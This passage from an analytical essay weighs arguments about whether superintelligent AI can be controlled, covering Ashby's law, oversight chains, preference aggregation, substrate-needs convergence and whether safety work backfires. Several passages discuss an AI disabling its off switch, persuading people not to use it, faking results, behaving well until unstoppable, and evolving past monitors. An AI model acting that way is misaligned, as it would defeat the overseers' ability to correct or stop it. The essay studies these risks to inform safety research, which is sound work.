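The nearest candidate comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety limits what a regulator with few responses can do. Suppose a system can suffer *D* different disturbances, the regulator has *R* responses, and no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The number of possible outcomes is then at least

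*D*/*R*.

A regulator that faces 12 disturbances and has 3 responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4. Yampolskiy quotes Ashby's comparison of the law to the conservation of energy. Ashby and Roger Conant later proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that because people can't model a superintelligence, they can't control one.

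Neither result shows that people can't control a more capable system. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem about models covers only optimal regulators, and that a regulator may be good enough without being optimal. Ashby's law allows for 4 outcomes that are all acceptable. The law also doesn't apply to an off switch, which breaks its condition about responses by turning the machine off whatever the machine was doing. One response can therefore deal with any number of disturbances, provided the machine can't disable the switch or persuade people not to use it, though a more capable machine would be better at both.

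The informal argument is that whoever is more intelligent ends up in charge. Yampolskiy sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. He thinks a controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it controlled, which leads to the same endless regress as having one AI verify another. He also argues that people can't predict what a superintelligence will do, since anyone who could work out all its decisions would be just as intelligent.

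Control rarely requires that much foresight. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win, and can end the game by walking away. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the proof leaves room for imperfect predictions, and ask how much predictability would be enough.

Yampolskiy himself raises the counterexample of babies, who get their far more capable parents to look after them. He replies that babies are safe but not in control, and that humanity faces the same choice between a guardian and freedom. This is a fair point about control, but he concedes that a weaker party can be safe with a stronger one. Babies are safe because evolution gave parents an attachment to their children, not because babies supervise their parents. Developers would have to give an AI something equally dependable.

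Adults also direct people who know more than they do. A client usually knows less law than her lawyer, and voters know less about interest rates than their central bank. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people can safely delegate power to central banks, courts and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, judge how well they perform, and take the power back. The client can likewise get a second lawyer's opinion or dismiss the first. These arrangements fail fairly often, but people can usually discover the failure and recover.

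Rost then considers a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited role in government and finds that it fails four of six tests for structural reasons. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting its powers and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two would remain, because citizens couldn't follow the reasons for its decisions and it would always have the power to interfere in their lives, even if it never did.

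He also finds that the checks on a superintelligence would weaken together, because they would all depend on the same human ability to understand what it was doing. By contrast, voters who can't follow a central bank's reasoning can still see whether prices are rising, and a court can still consider whether the bank has broken the law.

Rost's tests apply to a machine that governs, so one that only designed medicines would not have to pass all of them. Patients can tell whether a drug has stopped their pain without understanding the chemistry. Judging a system by its results works less well if the system can fake the results, or if it behaves well only until nobody can stop it. A lawyer can also deceive a client, but other lawyers can understand what that lawyer did.

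Developers have one advantage that clients lack, because they make the system and so have a chance to choose its goals. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but thinks it will seldom help in practice, because few developers care enough about safety. He bases this on attendance at a leading machine learning conference, where a safety workshop might attract 100 of the 10,000 people present. Even if each of those 100 were ten times as productive as anyone else, their share of the work would be

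(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900),

or about 9%. He takes this as the highest plausible chance that the first AGI will have been designed with safety in mind from the start. The estimate assumes that everyone who skipped the workshop ignores safety, and that any researcher is as likely as any other to build the first AGI, though very few companies could afford to. It is also a forecast about priorities, which companies could change by hiring different people.

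Researchers have some ideas for supervising systems more capable than the supervisor. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having several capable systems debate each other, but it warns that these methods might not work for superhuman systems. Another idea is a chain in which each system oversees a slightly more capable one. This would avoid the regress if each overseer could check the next system's work without being able to do that work itself. But errors would build up along the chain. If it had ten links, and each worked 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

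The people at the start of the chain are also slow. A system making 1,000 decisions a second would make 480 in about half a second, and a person who spent a minute on each would need an eight-hour day to review them. People could review a sample, or only the most important decisions if they had a trustworthy way to identify them.

The examples of lawyers and central banks refute the claim that the less capable can never direct the more capable. They don't show that people could direct a superintelligence, because in both cases people can still judge the results and take back the power they delegated. Nobody knows how much more capable than people a system can be before they lose those abilities.

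### Whose wishes the system should follow

Even if people could control a superintelligence, they would disagree about what it should do. Yampolskiy counts this as further evidence that the control problem has no solution, and he draws on theorems about combining people's preferences.

Suppose three residents of a town score three ways of crossing a river.

| Resident | Bridge | Ferry | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
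| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Carla | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 15 |

If the town votes on two options at a time, the bridge beats the ferry by two votes to one, the ferry beats the tunnel, and the tunnel beats the bridge. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, so they don't produce a ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions:

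- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, mentions Arrow's theorem but doesn't think it is the real problem for AI. He says the theorem results from constraints that "may not apply to AI systems", such as the assumption that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. If the residents' scores mean the same thing for all three, the town can add them up and build the bridge. Yampolskiy quotes the passage about Arrow at length but leaves out Eckersley's qualification. He does mark the omission, admit that he had to cherry-pick quotations, and urge readers to consult the originals.

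Eckersley is more worried about conflicts within ethics. Imagine a million people whose lives each score 100 for wellbeing. Adding another million whose lives score 50, and are still worth living, doesn't seem to make things worse. Having all two million score 80 instead seems better, because the average rises from 75 to 80 and everyone is equal. So two million people at 80 seem at least as good as one million at 100. Twenty rounds of this reasoning lead to a world of about a trillion people whose lives score just over 1, which is supposedly at least as good as the first. Most people reject that conclusion, even though each step looked reasonable. No complete ranking of populations is consistent with all these judgements.

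Eckersley argues that software for allocating doctors' time already has to weigh length of life against quality of life, and one person's welfare against another's. Letting an AI learn its objective from people doesn't remove the conflict between these aims, because the people who teach it make inconsistent choices too.

He prefers to build the uncertainty into the objective. The system could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare, or be 70% confident that one is better. He proves that breaking a circle of this kind requires uncertainty about at least two of the comparisons, because a system that is certain of every step from the first population to the last must also conclude that the last is at least as good as the first.

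An uncertain system still has to decide what to do. It could do nothing, choose at random, or ask a person, and Eckersley admits that none of these options is ideal. Yampolskiy objects to a similar proposal by Stuart Russell, arguing that a machine that doesn't know how it should do its job is not safely controlled. But a junior doctor who asks a senior colleague about a difficult case is easier to control than one who is always sure. Asking a person fails if the system isn't unsure often enough, or if the person doesn't understand the choice.

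Building codes settle conflicting interests without meeting every condition in these theorems. Taxpayers want a cheap bridge, and the people who live under it want a strong one. The target in the American code came from existing bridges, not from principles that everyone accepted, and the public has tolerated the result. Elections don't meet all of Arrow's conditions either, but countries still hold them. The theorems rule out a perfect way of combining people's wishes. A workable one may be enough for safety, because people who disagree about the best future can still agree that an AI should not kill them.

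But a code covers far less than a superintelligence might, and its authors can amend it when they find a mistake. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that programmers must at some point set an AI irrevocably in motion. Yampolskiy wants an "undo" button instead, and the survey he wrote with Brcic supports the idea. If most people came to regret the objective they had given a superintelligence, they could correct it only if someone still had the power to change it.

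## Whether safety can last

A superintelligence that was safe on its first day would still have to stay safe for as long as it ran. Some people argue that no system could do this, because a small yearly chance of failure eventually adds up to near certainty. The total risk can stay lower than that if the yearly chance shrinks quickly enough as people learn.

### How yearly risks add up

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every year it runs. The chance that it fails at some point within *n* years is

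1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 1% a year, this comes to about 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years.

But people who run a dangerous technology can learn from its faults, so the hazard rate may fall. Suppose it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of ever failing can't be greater than the sum of these yearly risks, which is

0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

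The system therefore has at most a 10% chance of failing in all future time, although it is never completely free of risk.

The hazard rate has to fall fast enough for this to work. If it is 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on), it approaches zero, but the sum of the yearly rates grows without limit, so the system is certain to fail eventually. Even then, the chance of failure is only about 13% after a million years and doesn't reach 50% for roughly 10<sup>30</sup> years. So anyone who claims that safety must fail has to explain why the hazard rate can't keep falling quickly and why the failure would come soon enough to matter.

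### Substrate-needs convergence

Landry and Ellen offer such an explanation, which they call substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material a thing is made of, such as silicon for a computer or flesh for a person. Their argument is about machinery that learns and can run, repair and replace all its own parts without people. It would include the mines, chemical plants and factories that supply those parts, and Ellen would count a fully automated economy as an example. Nobody has built anything like this yet.

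According to Will Petillo's summary in *Substrate Needs Convergence* (2024), they conclude that a version of this machinery that living things could survive is "impossible in principle". In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, he breaks the argument into nine steps and defends it only as plausible, taking no position on whether it is true. Most of the argument depends on four claims.

The first is that the machines will vary. Parts wear out, no factory makes perfect copies, and a system that learns keeps changing its own code. An old part can also gain a new use. Ellen's example is the hair-like growths on the front legs of small dinosaurs, which evolved into feathers that helped the animals glide and later fly.

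Some of the variants will then spread. Suppose a new kind of chip happens to affect its factory in a way that makes the factory produce more of those chips. The chip will become more common, although no person or machine planned this. If it starts as one component in a million and leaves 1% more copies per generation than the others, it will make up half of all components after about 1,400 generations. With a new generation every month, that would take about 116 years.

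Ellen stresses that this process needs no motive. In *the convergent dynamic we missed*, he contrasts it with convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring more computing power, which a system pursues through its own planning. Substrate-needs convergence comes from selection by the outside world, so even an AI with entirely kind intentions could be subject to it.

The next claim is that machines and people need different surroundings. Factories make silicon chips with heat and chemicals that would kill a person, and finished chips work without oxygen. People need air, water and something close to room temperature throughout their lives. If the components that spread are those that make the world more suitable for machines, the world will gradually become less suitable for people.

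Finally, Landry and Ellen claim that no control mechanism could stop this. To control its effects on the world, a system must sense its surroundings, model them, simulate what will happen, compare the result with its goals, and correct any difference. It can do each of these only partially. But selection acts on every physical effect that helps a component persist, whether or not it has been measured. Ellen calls this a "fundamental inequality" between control and evolution. He adds that selection would also weaken the control mechanism, because components would spread faster without it.

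Landry estimates that this process would destroy the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Evolution took billions of years to produce people, but Ellen expects machines to change much faster because they would start with working designs, copy code almost instantly, and build new hardware in days or months. These are good reasons to expect faster change, but they don't support a specific figure such as 500 years.

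### Whether control has to be perfect

*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* imagines a barrier between machines and organic life. It argues that the barrier must be "perfect for all time", because a new kind of machine that got through a single pinhole would multiply and consume everything on the other side.

One escape need not be fatal, for the same reason that one infection need not cause an epidemic. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each harmful component would make three copies of itself before wearing out, and monitors destroy 70% of the copies. Each component then leaves 0.9 successors on average, so the outbreak dies out after about ten components. If the monitors destroy only 60%, each component leaves 1.2 successors, and the outbreak may grow without limit. The monitors therefore have to keep the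 share they destroy above a threshold, which is much easier than destroying every copy.

Landry and Ellen could reply that the threshold would not stay fixed. The components that the monitors missed would multiply, just as bacteria that survive an antibiotic pass on their resistance. The monitors would have to improve at least as fast as the components evolved ways around them. Doctors have kept many infections under control this way for decades but have become less able to treat others, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the monitors could keep up.

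Ellen points out that the winner need not be the more intelligent side. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, can make a rat lose its fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. The parasite also infects about 30% of people. So a mindless organism can take over part of a much cleverer one, but the example doesn't show that such a takeover must be fatal, because humanity has survived the parasite.

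### Error correction

One commenter in the forum discussion suggested removing the variation that selection needs. Engineers can already store information with very few errors by keeping spare copies. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about three times in a million with three copies and about once in 100 million with five. A machine might preserve its original goals this way for a very long time.

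Ellen replied that this works for individual bits but not for everything built out of them. A Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, can arrive with every bit intact. A learning system is also supposed to change, so there is no stored original to check what it has just learned against. Ellen is right that copying a goal perfectly doesn't guarantee that a changed system will still act on it. But designers could keep a small, fixed part of the system that restricts the rest, like the filter that blocks illegal moves in a chess program. Landry and Ellen would have to show that no fixed part could be strong enough.

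Another commenter observed that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by using backups and cancelling small errors before they build up. A defender of the argument answered with the example of Boeing. The company and its regulator had procedures that should have kept an aircraft's door in place, and they had tightened control after two earlier crashes. A door still came off in flight because small oversights had combined in a way that nobody was looking for.

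The Boeing example shows that good procedures sometimes fail. Landry and Ellen need the stronger claim that procedures can't keep improving, and aviation is poor evidence for that because flying has become much safer over the decades. The defender argued that AI might be different. Engineers usually learn more about a machine as they use it, but an AI that keeps learning may create new unknowns faster than anyone can investigate the old ones.

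### Predicting the world and steering it

Petillo uses two examples from physics to explain why control might have a limit. The molecules in a box of gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions can keep growing until predictions of their paths are useless. He asks which of these the world as a whole resembles.

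Better measurement helps little in the second case. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a millionfold in 20 days. If the first measurement were 1,000 times more accurate, the error would reach the same size only ten days later.

However, a chaotic world may be possible to steer even if it is impossible to predict far ahead, because a controller can keep measuring and correcting instead of making one prediction at the start. Someone balancing a broom on her palm can't say where it will lean a minute from now, but she can move her hand whenever it begins to tip. If an error doubles each day and a controller then removes three quarters of it, the error is half as large at the end of each day as it was at the start.

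This works only for errors that somebody measures and can correct in time. Landry and Ellen worry mainly about effects that no one has thought to measure. A system could also look for new kinds of effect, and checking whether people are still healthy would reveal many dangers without anyone listing their causes. But the check might find the damage too late if it were slow to appear and impossible to undo.

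### Restraint that lasts

Designers might also give machines a lasting reluctance to harm the biosphere. A commenter on Ellen's post compared this to toilet training, which teaches children not to make a mess of their surroundings. An AI might have a similar instinct against pollution. A society of machines might even keep a rule for generations, as most Hindus in India have kept the rule against eating cows.

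Ellen answered that people and cows are both mammals and need much the same environment, while people and machines need different ones. Children depend on adults, so evolution favoured children who listened to them, but self-sufficient machines would not depend on anyone. A few people eating beef does little harm, but almost all machines would have to follow a rule of restraint, because a few that broke it could keep expanding.

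His last point is the most important, but it assumes that the other machines would let the rule-breakers expand. Human societies punish people who break important rules, and machines that valued the biosphere could do the same. Ellen doubts that a central authority over the machines would last, because selection would act on its parts too. He compares the machines to an invasive species in Australia, which can't collectively decide to leave for another island. But a machine society might have a government, which an invasive species lacks.

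A single AI that ran everything would have no outside competitors, but its parts could still compete with one another, as cancer cells compete with the rest of a body. One participant in the discussion listed the defences people have against cancer: most cells function normally, the immune system attacks those that don't, and medicine helps. When all of these fail, only one person dies. If a single AI ran the whole planet, the damage would not be limited in this way.

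A whale has far more cells than a person, but whales don't seem to get cancer correspondingly more often. Large animals apparently evolved better defences, so a bigger system doesn't have to be less stable. Designers could try to give an AI similar defences, but they would have no earlier generations of planetary AIs to test them in.

A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suggested that an aligned superintelligence would solve the problem by shutting itself down. He compared it to a villager bitten by a werewolf, who learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon and would kill himself first if there were no cure. One of the argument's defenders objected that an AI with any other goal would prefer to keep running, but the commenter had assumed an AI that wanted what people want. A better objection is that the order to shut down would have to reach every part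 of the system, and any parts that had already changed might not carry it out.

### The missing proof

A commenter on Petillo's post called the fifth step the main crux, and Ellen agreed. This step is the claim that a superintelligence would need more control to preserve its values than any system could ever have. Petillo leaves the proof for elsewhere. When a reader asked where to find it, Ellen replied that it used an unfamiliar formal language, and that people would first have to spend time understanding the shape of the argument. New mathematics can take years to understand, but until other people have checked the proof, they have only the informal arguments for accepting the step.

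Ellen also asks his critics to show that evolutionary forces are simple enough for a machine to model and correct. The lack of an answer is a good reason not to build such machines, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. The same is true of Yampolskiy's demand for a proof that AI can be controlled. One commenter said it would be easy to invent toy worlds in which a controller could manage everything that mattered. If so, logic alone can't rule out control, and the argument must depend on facts about the real world, such as how fast harmful components would spread and how many would be caught by monitors.

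The argument is most useful as a warning about machinery that no longer needs people. As long as people make the parts, they can choose designs that suit human needs, as they do with aircraft. Ellen expects companies to give up this control gradually because automated labour will be cheaper. Governments could try to prevent that by requiring people to stay in charge of chip factories and power stations. This rule would be costly, and people might struggle to enforce it against a system far more capable than they are, but it would remove one of the conditions the argument depends on.

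### Whether most problems are unsolvable

Ellen is pessimistic for a separate reason. He believes that most engineering problems people can specify have no solution, so anyone who has not yet studied AI safety should start by expecting it to have none. He suggests that people assume otherwise because they hear mainly about the problems engineers solved, which is the same survivorship bias that affects lists of past false alarms.

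"Most" is hard to interpret here, because there is no natural way to count problems. For any task, such as building a bridge across a certain river, one can state an impossible problem ("build the bridge and don't build it") and one that anybody can solve ("build the bridge or don't build it"). A count of conceivable problems is therefore no guide to whether a particular one can be solved. Engineers also don't pick problems at random. They usually choose ones that resemble problems they have already solved, and a much higher share of such problems is presumably solvable.

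Ellen could accept this and say that AI safety doesn't resemble the problems engineers have solved. He describes it as one of the most complex and dangerous engineering problems anyone could think of. This is a better argument, but it compares AI safety with particular problems and no longer relies on what most problems are like.

One of his historical examples also suggests what may happen after an impossibility proof. Computer scientists wanted a database spread over many computers that would always give up-to-date answers, always respond, and keep working when connections between the computers failed. They proved that no database can do all three. Engineers then built useful databases that did slightly less, such as ones that sometimes gave answers a few seconds old. A commenter pointed out that people had also solved easier versions of other problems on Ellen's list. For AI, an easier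 version might be an acceptable risk over a limited period. The number of unsolvable problems is no reason to think this version is impossible, so Ellen would need substrate-needs convergence or some other argument to rule it out.

He offers the count as a reason to start questioning whether a solution exists, not as conclusive evidence. He also suggests that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars looking for a way to control AI should spend a few million investigating whether there is one. That is sensible even for an optimist, since a good proof of impossibility would prevent much wasted work, and a failed attempt might reveal where a solution could lie.

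### Whether safety work makes failure worse

If failure is certain, safety work might do harm by postponing it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A friend who gave it to her would help her climb higher, and she might then die from the fall instead of breaking a few bones. They suggest that safety measures may likewise keep an AI system running until it is powerful enough to cause a much worse disaster.

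Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen. They define one as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

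It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a philosophical puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe, but they find it surprisingly difficult to refute.

The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose a failure now would do 2 units of harm, and a safety measure would postpone it until it did 10. If the measure also has a probability *q* of preventing failure altogether, the expected harm with the measure is 10(1 − *q*), which is less than 2 only if *q* is above 0.8. This requirement is demanding, but a measure could meet it, whereas no measure could help if failure were certain and the other premises held.

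Cappelen and colleagues consider three responses, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or devices, and because each step towards perfection is harder than the last. For example, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Doing damage doesn't require such precision. AI could help to improve safety, but it would also become more capable of harm, and a disaster might happen even if the danger exceeded the safeguards only briefly.

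These are good reasons to think that the yearly risk will never be zero. They don't make failure certain, because the yearly risks may shrink fast enough that their total stays small. The optimist must also allow for the growing harm. If the hazard rate falls by a tenth each year while the harm from a failure rises by a tenth, each year's expected harm is at most 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the previous year's, and the total over all time is finite. If the harm rises by a fifth instead, the multiplier becomes 1.08, and the same fall in the hazard rate is no longer enough to keep expected harm down. So the optimist needs safety to improve quickly for as long as the possible harm keeps growing, though it need not be perfect.

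Mitigation counters the second premise by reducing the damage when a failure happens, like putting cushions under the climber. In the example with 2 and 10 units, a measure that also reduced the later harm from 10 to 4 would need only more than a 50% chance of preventing failure. Cappelen and colleagues object that undoing damage is often harder than preventing it, and that nobody can bring back the dead.

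They also worry that mitigation could make the date of failure less predictable. If harm grows with the square of the time in years, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm. If failure is equally likely in year 2 or year 8, the average date is the same, but the average harm is (4 + 64)/2, or 34. This matters only if mitigation does spread out the dates, and they suggest that it would without giving evidence. They accept that some measures both prevent and soften failures. Handles fixed to the rock, which they admit "could be a great idea", would make the climb easier and also give the climber something to grab as she fell.

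### What happens after the first failure

Holists object that the argument considers only the first failure. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues themselves, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, because that attack is now on the town. But it still saves 2,000 lives, so nobody would call it a mistake.

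They reply that AI may not be like this, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent the later ones. The example with 2 and 10 units shows how likely this would have to be. Suppose that without a safety measure, an early failure does 2 units of harm and has a probability *r* of persuading people to stop. If they carry on, the failure that does 10 units happens later anyway. The expected harm is then

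2 + 10(1 − *r*),

compared with 10 if the measure only postpones the first failure. Leaving out the measure is better only if *r* is greater than 0.2. So the argument against safety work needs more than a 20% chance that the smaller disaster would prevent the larger one.

Nobody knows whether an early disaster would prevent a later one. The break-in at Hugging Face did not persuade companies to stop building more capable AI, but it killed no one, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people would surely have more effect. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people learn quickly enough from failures to keep up with AI. If they are right, the early disaster is less likely to prevent the later one, which weakens their case for letting the early one happen.

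Another holist might argue that AI's benefits before the failure outweigh the harm. If the extra years of operation brought 3 units of benefit, for instance from new medicines, the safety measure would only need to have a more than 50% chance of preventing failure, since 10(1 − *q*) − 3 would then have to be less than 2. Cappelen and colleagues think such calculations are too speculative to rely on, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. This is fair, but their second premise requires an equally speculative estimate of how much worse a later failure would be.

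The argument also treats every safety measure as if it worked like chalk, letting AI become more powerful before it first fails. But a limit on how capable a system may become, or a rule that developers must pause after a serious incident, would prevent that, so the third premise would be false. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that governments might respond to their argument by banning some kinds of AI research. They are right, though, that a measure can be dangerous if it makes a product seem safe enough to attract more money and speed up its development. A company that proposes a safeguard should therefore be able to explain what the safeguard would encourage it to build next.

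### Why bridges don't have to last for ever

Cappelen and colleagues exempt most ordinary safety measures from their argument, including checklists for aircraft maintenance. Checklists don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous in future. They may have encouraged airlines to buy larger planes, which kill more people when they crash, but Cappelen and colleagues note that most people think the benefits of air travel outweigh this harm.

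Replacing a bridge's rusted cable similarly postpones a collapse without making it much worse, because the bridge still carries about the same traffic. Maintenance also lowers the yearly chance of collapse. If a neglected bridge began with a one-in-a-million yearly chance and that chance doubled every decade, it would reach about one in 1,000 after a century. Inspectors look for the rust and cracks that cause such an increase, and repairs can reverse much of it.

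Engineers also don't promise that a bridge will stand forever. The American code is based on a design life of 75 years, and when repairs no longer make sense, the owner can close and demolish the bridge. If people keep building bridges, one will eventually collapse, but the others will remain standing and engineers can learn from the wreck.

AI companies can follow part of this practice by inspecting their models, correcting faults and withdrawing old versions, so that each system needs to be safe only until it is retired. But an AI system, unlike a bridge, might help to design its successor and pass on a fault. If each handover had the same one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a disastrous fault, the chance of at least one in 1,000 handovers would again be about 63%. People could reduce this risk by checking each successor independently, as long as they could still reject the new system and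 switch off the old one. They might no longer be able to do either with the self-sufficient machinery that Landry and Ellen describe.
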